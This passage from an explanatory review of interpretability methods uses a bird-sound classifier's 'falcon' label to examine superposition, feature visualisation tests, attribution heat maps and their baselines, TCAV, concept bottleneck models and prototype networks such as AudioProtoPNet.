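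Whether the triangle is better than leaving croak out depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, independently of the others, and measure the error as the squared difference between what was present and what the later layer reads. If each feature occurs in one clip in a hundred, leaving croak out gives an average error of 0.01 per clip. The triangle's average error is about 0.00015, some 66 times smaller, because it only goes wrong when two or more features occur together. If each feature occurs in every second clip, leaving croak out is better, with an average error of 0.5 against the triangle's 0.56. Training lowers the error, so it favours superposition when features are sparse, which here means that each is absent from most inputs.

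Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained such networks. When features were nearly always present, the networks stored the most important ones separately and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and more complex shapes. Without the cut at zero, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because the harm from false read-outs outweighs the benefit. A layer with many units can store far more features than it has units, because although only *n* directions can be at exact right angles in a layer with *n* units, the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

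Naming the units fails because each one responds to more than one feature. The second unit in the table is positive for hoots, negative for croaks and zero for chatter, so the best name for it is probably "hoot minus croak". The first is at 0.5 both when the clip contains chatter and a hoot and when it contains chatter at half strength. All three features have clear names, but the names belong to directions rather than single units, so someone who studied one unit at a time would never find them.

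Superposition also explains why the earlier researchers partly succeeded. In some of their networks, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden units as well, which gives individual units a special status. Many units then represented a single feature, particularly when the features were not very sparse. As sparsity increased, more units became polysemantic, and one network could contain both kinds. This agrees well with what Bau and colleagues found when they mixed AlexNet's activations, and with Mu and Andreas's sample, in which most units had a theme but a large minority did not.

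It is less certain how far this extends to full-sized networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalise, and they doubt that the neat geometry does. The cars stored in dog units are direct evidence from one real classifier. Perch meets the conditions for superposition. It scores 14,795 classes from 1,536 numbers, nearly ten classes for each number, and any one species is absent from almost every clip. Perch has too few numbers to give each species its own unit, but that doesn't prove superposition, because a modest number of shared features like harshness and speed could tell thousands of species apart in combination.

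If features do share units, the weights between those features also become harder to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections that exist only because features share units. They consider these connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining the whole network. The problem is somewhat smaller when explaining only one falcon call, because most of the unwanted connections lead from features that are absent in a single clip.

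The natural response is to look for the directions themselves, which is what researchers now do with sparse autoencoders.

### Whether the pictures help anyone predict

Even when a unit has one clear meaning, someone has to recognise it. A popular aid is feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to make the unit's activation as high as possible. Olah and colleagues argued that the resulting picture shows what causes the activation, because everything in it was added to raise the activation. If they are right, people who have seen such pictures should be able to predict how the activation will change when something in a photograph changes.

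Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this in 2021 with 323 people recruited online. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, one with a square patch where it lowered the activation most and one with the patch where it lowered the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. Some participants had nine synthetic reference pictures, some had nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, and some had no reference pictures. The two lead authors also took the test to give a rough upper limit on performance.

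| Reference pictures | Online participants | The two lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key spot | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the share of correct predictions that people make with it minus the share they make without it. The synthetic pictures had a utility of seven percentage points, the same as a handful of ordinary photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered gives 63% correct answers without any reference pictures. The test is hard because a square patch rarely covers exactly the thing that matters. People did very well on some units, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but only a little better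 than chance on most.

Larger networks have more units and so less need to use one unit for several features, which could make them easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by comparing nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. Their task was easier than the one in 2021. They saw pictures that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

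With photographs for reference, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither the network's size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, and people did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. All of these networks are old by now, but the data show no sign that units were becoming easier to name.

The 80% also applies only to choices between the two most extreme photographs in the whole collection, one from each end. When Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs from around the top 1% of a unit's activations, which is still far from ordinary, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to guessing. So people had learned what a unit does at its most extreme but little about the rest of its range. This is a serious limitation for explaining a falcon label, because few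 of the units behind the score are likely to be near their maximum on any one clip.

### Detectors that a network can do without

All this work assumes that the units people can name are important to the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a version of that assumption. They measured each unit's selectivity as the difference between its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of those two averages. A unit that averages 3 for falcons and 1 for everything else would score 0.5, and one that is active only for falcons would score 1.

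Earlier researchers had mostly switched off selective units in trained networks to see how much accuracy fell. Their results conflicted. The method can also make an essential job look unimportant, because switching off one unit does little harm if others do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos instead intervened during training, by adding a term to the measure of error that penalised or rewarded selectivity in every layer except the last.

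Discouraging selectivity made one network over 2 percentage points more accurate. In another, cutting average selectivity to two fifths of its normal level did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it nearly to zero reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. A further check showed that, for the most part, the selectivity had not simply moved from single units into combinations of units.

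A plain-language article from Meta AI (2020), where both researchers worked, compares studying selective units to studying a car's exhaust to find out what makes it move. It argues that if networks without "cat neurons" recognise cats just as well, cat neurons are the wrong place to look for an explanation.

This conclusion goes a bit too far. Networks that can do without selective units under special training might still depend on them after ordinary training. The experiment also concerns selectivity for classes, and the terms needed to explain a falcon label are mostly not classes. A unit that detected fast repetition would be active for falcons, woodpeckers, crickets and many others, so it would have a low selectivity score, but it could still be exactly what the birdwatcher is looking for. The results do count against a "falcon unit", but that would have been a disappointing explanation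 anyway, because it doesn't explain why the unit was active.

Leavitt and Morcos drew a more convincing general warning from this work. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they argue that a vivid picture of what a unit responds to makes people feel that they understand the network, whether or not the picture is accurate. They advise that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness". In one of their examples, a unit responds to static, like the snow on an old television. A program that searches for the best possible input to that unit may produce a plain grey square, which resembles nothing the unit normally responds to. They also point out that finding a unit with a clear meaning is weak evidence, because it rarely shows whether the network relies on that unit. A stronger claim predicts what will go wrong, and on which inputs, when someone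 removes the unit.

A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reported test results that support the warning. Feature visualisations were no more useful for prediction than a few photographs, even though they seem to give insight.

### Descriptions written by other models

Human testing is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running their test on all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a tiny network, would cost about 25,000 dollars. Most researchers therefore now leave both the naming and the marking to AI models.

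In the usual procedure, described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a language model looks at inputs that activate a unit and writes a description in plain English. A model then makes predictions about the unit from the description alone, and their accuracy is the description's score. OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to simulate the unit's activations. In Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, the model only predicts which inputs activate the unit. This and the use of openly available models make Delphi about 150 times cheaper. Researchers now use both systems mainly on the output of sparse autoencoders. The principle is right because it rewards a description for the predictions it supports rather than for sounding plausible. But the score measures how well a model can use the description, and people may do worse.

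The inputs used to write a description can also mislead. If most of the pictures that activate a unit show dogs on grass, the description may name the dogs or the grass, regardless of which one the unit responds to. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, address this by testing descriptions on new pictures. Their system, SIEVE, sorts the patches that most strongly activate a unit into groups that look alike, so that a polysemantic unit can have several descriptions. It picks words for each group from a list of concepts, has an image generator draw pictures from those words, and feeds the pictures to the network. Each description's score is the share of its pictures that strongly activate the unit. For one unit, SIEVE proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first scored 26% and the second 98%, so it kept only the second.

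On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, descriptions from SIEVE scored 86% on average, compared with 45% for Network Dissection and 58% for the best of the other earlier methods. This is real progress on the problem of wrong names. However, the test checks only whether the described feature activates the unit, not whether other features do too. It shows that curly coats activate the unit, but a unit that responded to any kind of fur would pass just as easily, and someone who relied on the description would wrongly expect it not to respond to a smooth-haired dog.

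The 86% figure also excludes some units. SIEVE first checks whether a unit's highest activations stand out clearly from its typical ones, and discards the unit if they don't, because it may have no well-defined function. That is sensible for a catalogue of reliable names, but the units such a filter would discard still contribute to a falcon score.

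## Does a heat map of the recording say why?

Unlike most units, the values in a spectrogram have clear meanings, so many researchers start with the input and use attribution to find which parts of it mattered. Colouring the spectrogram by the credit each part receives gives a heat map, on which our falcon's strokes might form a bright patch.

### Sharing out the credit

Several methods start from each input's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the toy network, the gradients of the falcon's lead over the jay are the coefficients of the short formula: 1.2 for harshness, 2.7 for speed and −5.4 for rising pitch. "Gradient times input" multiplies each gradient by its input's value. For the toy's falcon call (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), this gives the same contributions as before, 1.08, 2.16 and −1.08, which add up to the lead of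 2.16.

However, gradients only describe the effect of small changes to the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a network with one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though nothing else could have produced the output.

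Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

credit of input *i* = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score, x is the clip, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the clip. The credits always add up to the clip's score minus the baseline's score, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

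The toy's smoother call (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) shows why the averaging matters. With a jay-like call (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) as the baseline, the falcon's lead rises by 3.33, from −1.62 to 1.71. Multiplying the gradients at the smoother call by the changes in the inputs accounts for only 0.15 of this rise, because the second hidden unit is at zero there. But that unit is active for 88% of the way from the baseline to the smoother call. Integrated gradients includes that stretch and attributes −0.99 to harshness, 1.79 to speed and 2.53 to pitch, which add up to 3.33.

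Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the score and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's credit among the units that fed it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, explain that the total stays the same at every step, though there are several rules for dividing it. The simplest rule divides it in proportion to what each input supplied. In the toy's original call, the first hidden unit adds 3.42 to the falcon's lead, and harshness receives 2.70 of that. The second adds −1.26, and harshness receives −1.62 of that, so harshness ends up with 1.08. This is the same as before because a common version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases, if the baseline is zero.

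Shapley values come from the theory of how to share costs fairly. To compute them, one switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time and averages the change in score from each switch over every possible order. Three inputs have only six orders, but Perch's 64,000 have far too many to try, so programs such as SHAP estimate the result. With silence as the baseline, the toy's call gets 1.28 for harshness, 1.70 for speed and −0.82 for pitch. The total is still 2.16, but the shares differ from those of the other methods because some orders include odd sounds, such as a call that is fast but neither harsh nor rising, for which one hidden unit is off. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that combinations unlike anything in training could distort the credits.

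They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected versions. Even if the method is unique, the user still has to choose the baseline.

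### Compared with what?

That choice can change the explanation completely. These are the credits from integrated gradients for the toy's falcon call with two different baselines:

| Credit for | Compared with silence (0, 0, 0) | Compared with a jay-like call (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Harshness | +1.08 | 0 |
| Speed | +2.16 | +1.62 |
| Pitch | −1.08 | +2.16 |
| Total | 2.16 | 3.78 |

Both columns describe the same network, call and decision, but harshness contributes nothing in the second, because the jay-like call is equally harsh. The falcon call's slight rise in pitch counts against the label when the comparison is silence. When the comparison is the jay-like call, which rises much more, pitch becomes the main reason for the label. The birdwatcher's "level in pitch" also implies a comparison with other birds' calls, since a call is only notable for being level if others are not.

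Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for a photograph classifier, but more than one input can meet that condition. In the toy, silence gives a lead of zero, but so does a call with ratings of 0.9, 0 and 0.2, and compared with that call, speed gets all the credit. Silence is also not entirely neutral, because no forest recording is completely silent and a network may never have been trained on one that was. A heat map is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is stated, just as the question "why falcon?" is incomplete without a rival label.

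### Maps that survive a scrambled network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Grad-CAM weights the activations in the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because it produced much the same map however many layers were random. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines and needs no training.

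With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the pattern of positive and negative credits broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the network computes. On a spectrogram, such a map could trace the falcon's call only because the call is louder than its surroundings.

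*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the methods that failed the original test by showing that the outcome depends on the pictures. When each picture contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. So failing the test doesn't make a method useless. Passing it is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them.

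### What a credit does not imply

A large positive credit for speed doesn't imply that a faster call would have scored even higher, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For example, two networks might score calls by speed alone. In the first, the score is 2.7 times the speed. In the second, it climbs to 3.00 at a speed of 0.6 and then falls, reaching 2.16 at 0.8. Both give our call, whose speed is 0.8, a score of 2.16, and both give silence zero. A complete method must therefore credit speed with 2.16 in both cases, yet playing the call slightly faster would raise the first score and lower the second.

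The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear roughly means that if a network only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's credit depends on its own effect alone. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes something outside the small range of changes the user is asking about, and that the possible networks are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Under these assumptions, for any credit and any behaviour near the clip, there is a network that has both. Someone who knows only the credit therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at predicting whether a change will raise the score, or whether it will have any effect.

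The impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee for all networks. The credits may still be reliable for a particular trained network, and they are reliable for a linear model. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which work for sufficiently small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image tests were rather unfair to heat maps, because they measured the effect of changing a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range, whereas people look at whole regions. The tests also used a program applying cut-off rules in place of human users.

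In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, blurring everything in the reference photographs except the key spot did not improve people's predictions. This is only a hint about how people would do with a heat map, because the experiment tested single units rather than whole decisions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on altered inputs. They calculate that, in the worst case, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% reliability whether a network is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark. Testing a slowed-down falcon call takes only one more run, but someone must first think of testing the call's speed.

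Another problem is that neighbouring values in a spectrogram tend to rise and fall together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated inputs can be both faithful and stable. Equally accurate networks can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is right for one network can be wrong for another. This instability matters more to someone who retrains Perch every year than to someone explaining one label from one fixed network. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that crediting inputs individually fails even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes crediting groups of them. Grouping seems sensible for a property like harshness, but someone has to find the right groups.

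### Heat maps of animal sounds

*Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues, 2025) compared four explanation methods on Bewick's wren, a songbird whose songs vary by region. The network told two regional variants apart with 94.8% accuracy. LIME, which hides random pieces of the spectrogram and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, highlighted different areas each time it was run on the same spectrogram, and sometimes marked empty ones. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, both mostly highlighted repeated notes near the end of the song, where people also hear the difference most easily.

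Faruqui and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the network uses biologically relevant features. They prefer DeepLIFT because it marks only the song, while Grad-CAM often also marked the reverberation after one variant's song, which they treat as a flaw in the method. But the network might really have used the reverberation, for instance because birds of that variant sang in places with more echo. Grad-CAM's map would then be the more faithful one, and nobody can tell from the maps alone whether the network used the reverberation.

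Grad-CAM would also be coarse on Perch. The model's final grid is 5 by 3, so the map would have only 15 cells, each covering about a second of sound. A fast series of falcon notes could fit inside one cell.

In other comparisons, the methods' maps differ less. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) applied four methods to recordings of machines, and all four concentrated on the low to middle frequencies, though some maps were much finer than others. Different networks can still produce very different maps for the same sounds. In *Explainable classification of goat vocalizations using convolutional neural networks*, a purpose-built network concentrated on particular frequency bands, while a standard image network used almost the whole spectrogram. The researchers found these maps harder to interpret than maps of photographs, because a map of a dog picture may pick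 out fur or eyes, while theirs picked out regions of a certain shape or a band of pitch.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) carried out what is probably the most careful check of such maps for sound, in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They took recordings with known event times, replaced short stretches with silence or noise, and estimated how much each tenth of a second mattered to the network. For a network that detects the spoken word "little", the important moments matched the word almost perfectly. Noise worked better as a replacement for drum sounds, and silence worked better for speech, music and dogs, so here too the result depends on what replaces the original sound. A common measure of faithfulness is how far the network's score falls when the highest-ranked stretches are removed. On the drums, a SHAP-based method came out best by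 this measure but worst when checked against the known event times.

### Wind, coughs and copyright tags

Defenders of heat maps can point out that it is sometimes enough to know which parts of an input affected a network's decision. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier of photographs that recognised horses by a copyright tag found on many of the horse pictures in its training set. A heat map of a single picture could reveal this, but ordinary accuracy tests could not, since the test pictures had the tag too. Such a classifier resembles Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to its questioner.

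The same method works with sound. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" clips in a collection of emotional speech, so that a network could learn to detect coughs instead of happiness. They then used their maps to uncover the shortcut. A map like this could help the quarry's owner if it showed that a falcon score came from a part of the recording with no falcon.

However, a map can only separate cues that lie in different places. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a classifier of spoken digits that learned to answer "zero" whenever it detected added noise. The noise ran through the whole clip, so a map over time showed little beyond some credit for the moments before and after the word. A map over frequency made the problem clear because the credit lay below 50 hertz. Spectrograms have both axes, which helps, but wind and a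 bird can still overlap in both time and frequency.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried this combination in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained a sound classifier on bird clips that all contained wind. Its average recall (the share of clips it classified correctly, averaged over the bird and non-bird classes) was 0.889 when the test bird clips contained wind and 0.713 when they didn't, so it had apparently learned to rely on the wind. They kept the tenth of each clip that a heat map over time marked as most important, had six audio-language models describe it, and used another language model to find recurring themes in the descriptions. For three other shortcuts, such as laughter in clips of applause, the themes included the right word. For the birds, the themes were "bird chirping" and "continuous sound", and someone would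 have to listen to the clips to discover that the continuous sound was wind.

One can also test for background cues without a heat map. *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals* (2018) recommends giving the classifier recordings of the background alone, on which it should do no better than chance. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. For the quarry, a few recordings of the cliffs without falcons would be more convincing than a heat map. But someone has to suspect the cliffs before running this test, and a heat map is a good way to notice that they might matter.

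### Where, but not what or how

At best, a heat map shows where in the recording the decisive evidence was, without identifying that evidence. In *The evolutionary structure of acoustic learnability*, Cortés-Parra, Hortúa and Ríos-Orjuela (2026) made Grad-CAM maps for a network that recognises 667 South American bird species. For one pipit, the map was brightest over the first notes of a trill. The researchers sensibly decline to treat the maps as evidence of which acoustic features caused the label.

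Heat maps for different properties can look almost the same. Furby and colleagues studied networks that first predict named properties of a photographed bird and then its species. In some of the networks, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" on a picture of a Bewick's wren were very similar, and both spread over most of the bird. A likely reason is that the training labels gave the properties of each species rather than those visible in each photograph, so a network could recognise the wren as a whole and infer its properties from that.

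Measuring the highlighted sound could supply the missing property. *Beyond saliency* (2025) does something like this for emotional speech by linking the highlighted segments to acoustic cues that experts use. This gives people words they can understand, but measuring the sound does not show which of its properties the network responded to.

A map also leaves out how the network combined its evidence, a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge for integrated gradients. In an example adapted from theirs, one network's falcon score is the lower of a call's harshness and speed, and another's is just the harshness. For a call with a harshness of 0.3 and a speed of 0.9, both scores are 0.3, and integrated gradients with silence as the baseline attribute the whole score to harshness in both networks. But if the call's speed drops to 0.1, the first score drops to 0.1 and the second stays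 at 0.3. Shapley values for the original call would distinguish these two networks, since they split the first one's score equally between harshness and speed. They would not distinguish the first network from a third that adds half the harshness to a sixth of the speed.

A bright patch over the falcon's strokes would therefore fit the explanation "harsh, fast and level in pitch", but it would also fit any one of those properties alone, or a mixture that birders have no word for. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to put each into words and test whether the network uses the properties it describes.

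## Can the decision be put in concepts people already have?

Researchers have tried several ways of connecting words like "harsh" and "fast" to a network. They look for a concept in a trained network's activations, build networks that must classify using named concepts or stored examples, or train a second network to write out a reason. All of these produce something a birdwatcher could read, but it is harder to show that the label depends on the concepts and on little else.

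### A direction for "fast"

A concept can be a direction across many units, so researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept from the network's activations. If the probe works on new clips, the activations contain information about the concept.

*Beyond task performance* (2026) examines how much information six models of animal sound retain about 88 measurable properties of a recording, and finds large differences between the models. According to the paper, it is largely unclear which properties drive the models' decisions. Probing alone can't determine this, because a network may retain information that has no effect on the label. For example, Perch's 1,536 numbers may well reveal how loud a clip is even if loudness doesn't affect the falcon score.

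In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues added a test of whether the concept affects the output. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), defines a concept by examples. For the falcon, a researcher would collect a few dozen clips of fast calls and a set of random clips, run them through the network, and record the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the fast-call clips from the random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the fast-call clips.

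The next step is to measure how quickly the falcon score changes as the activations move in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the clip's activations in the chosen layer, h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a falcon score, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. In the toy network, speeding up a call raises the first hidden unit by 0.5 for every 0.4 it lowers the second, so v for "fast" could be (0.78, −0.62). The falcon score is twice the first unit, minus the second, so its sensitivity to "fast" is 2 × 0.78 + 0.62, or about 2.2. The jay score's sensitivity is about −2.0. The TCAV score is the share of a class's examples with positive sensitivity.

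Any two sets of examples produce some direction, even if the "concept" set was chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and reject a concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed one result in which dots seemed to matter for recognising zebras.

Kim and colleagues also tested their method, TCAV, where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of which were wrong, so that a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then measured each network's accuracy without the captions to see which it had learned to use. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who saw heat maps from two of the networks picked the more important of the two cues only 52% of the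 time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

For our falcon call, though, a positive sensitivity to "fast" would mean only that a small push in the "fast" direction raises the score, which could also be true of a slow call. In the last layer, the score is a plain weighted sum of the activations, so the sensitivity is identical for every clip and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. We would have to use an earlier layer and also check how far the call's own activations lie in the "fast" direction.

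The examples can mislead too. If most of the fast clips happen to be harsh, the vector will partly represent harshness. Kim and colleagues recommend training the classifier to distinguish two related concepts, such as stripes and dots. For the falcon, these could be fast and slowed-down versions of the same calls. With that precaution, TCAV could support the claim that speed counted in favour of the label. It could not show that "harsh, fast and level in pitch" was the whole reason, because it tests only the concepts someone thought of and doesn't measure what those concepts leave out.

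### Predicting the concepts first

In a concept bottleneck model, named concepts are meant to account for the whole decision. The model first predicts the concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The toy network is like the second half of such a model, since it starts from ratings for harshness, speed and rising pitch. The first half would compute those ratings from the spectrogram.

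Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that almost any network can be converted into a concept bottleneck model. They gave one layer as many units as there were concepts and trained each unit to predict its own concept. The designers choose the names first, so they don't have to name the units afterwards. If the model wrongly rates a slow call as fast, a user can also correct that one rating and see whether the label is still "falcon".

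The main test in "Concept Bottleneck Models" used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. One half of the model predicts these attributes from the photograph, and the other half predicts the species from the attributes. When the halves were trained separately, the model named the right species for about 76% of the photographs, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. Training them together, so that errors in the species label could also adjust the attribute predictions, raised accuracy to 80%. On knee X-rays the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary one, so using concepts doesn't always reduce accuracy.

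Some of the gain from joint training may come from concept leakage, where a unit's output carries more information than whether its concept is present. Suppose the unit for "fast" gives 0.91 for falcons and 0.97 for woodpeckers. Both count as fast, but the back half can use the difference to tell the birds apart, and someone reading the explanation would see only "fast".

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated how much of the reported accuracy the concepts can account for. They trained classifiers on the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models score above 70%. The gap is large, though Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy (a single online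 worker labelled each picture) and a network may pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no answer loses.

Much of the trouble comes from the training labels. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what annotators saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, yet the bottleneck models match the majority labels about 95% of the time. The models must therefore be recognising the bird and filling in its typical attributes, as the heat maps from Furby and colleagues' networks had suggested, although they were designed to identify the bird from its attributes.

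Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score depended on a patch only 33 pixels across. The share of species identifiable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even then, the scores for body attributes peaked near the right part of the bird only 18% of the time, compared with 80% for head attributes, because the head is a good clue to the species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs gave a better balance, with 46% for body attributes and 59% for head attributes.

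The second experiment also included a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the species label in 19% of cases. The label therefore depended on information in the blurred area that the displayed concept scores barely reflected.

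To train a bottleneck model for bird sound, someone would have to rate individual clips for attributes such as harshness and speed, and no such ratings exist for most of Perch's 1.54 million recordings. Copying the attributes from a field guide would be easier, but every falcon recording would then be labelled harsh, fast and level, and a unit named "fast" could score perfectly by recognising falcons instead of speed.

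*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which the model must also be able to predict each stored number from its concept alone. A number that depends only on whether the call is fast can't carry any other information. But if the concepts are too few to identify the species, excluding other information will presumably make the model less accurate.

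### This call resembles that one

Birders also explain by example, saying that a bird sounded like that recording from the quarry. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier called ProtoPNet that works in a similar way and needs no list of attributes. During training it learns a set of prototypes for each class, each tied to a patch of a training photograph. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how the network classifies a new picture. It converts the picture into a grid of activations, compares every position with each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class.

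Duke Today's *This A.I. Birdwatcher Lets You ‘See’ Through the Eyes of a Machine* reports that the model correctly identified the birds in the CUB photographs up to 84% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that a single ProtoPNet was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type, and that they had to combine several to match some of the best networks.

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *AudioProtoPNet*, adapted the design to bird sound. They first trained an ordinary network, ConvNeXt, on about 1.5 million five-second clips of 9,734 species. Then they froze it and replaced its output layer with a prototype layer, which they trained. Each species has its own prototypes, and five per species were enough. The similarity to a prototype is highest when the activations at some position in the spectrogram point in the same direction as the prototype, whatever their size. Each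 species' score starts at −2, and similarities can only add to it. If the weights are still at their starting value of 1, similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would bring a falcon's score to 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82.

Averaged over seven collections of field recordings, the results were:

| Model | Clip with the species outranks one without it (AUROC) | Average precision across species | Top label correct |
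|---|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet, five prototypes | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.84 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Perch (earlier version) | 0.84 | 0.36 | 61% |

So the prototypes didn't reduce accuracy here, and seem to have improved it. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that comparing prototypes with each position separately helped, whereas ConvNeXt averages over all positions first. But the prototype model also had 40 million more parameters and a second round of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prototypes. The version of Perch it outperformed was also an earlier one, not Perch 2.

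Some prototypes match sounds that birders already distinguish. For the mountain chickadee, one matched the whistled song, two matched the first and second parts of the "chick-a-dee" call, and another matched the gurgling song. But the remaining one matched all three sounds. One of the yellow-rumped warbler's prototypes matched mostly background noise, two were duplicates, and none covered its flight or alarm calls. An explanation that cites the noise prototype could still be useful, because a listener would notice that the prototype contained no warbler.

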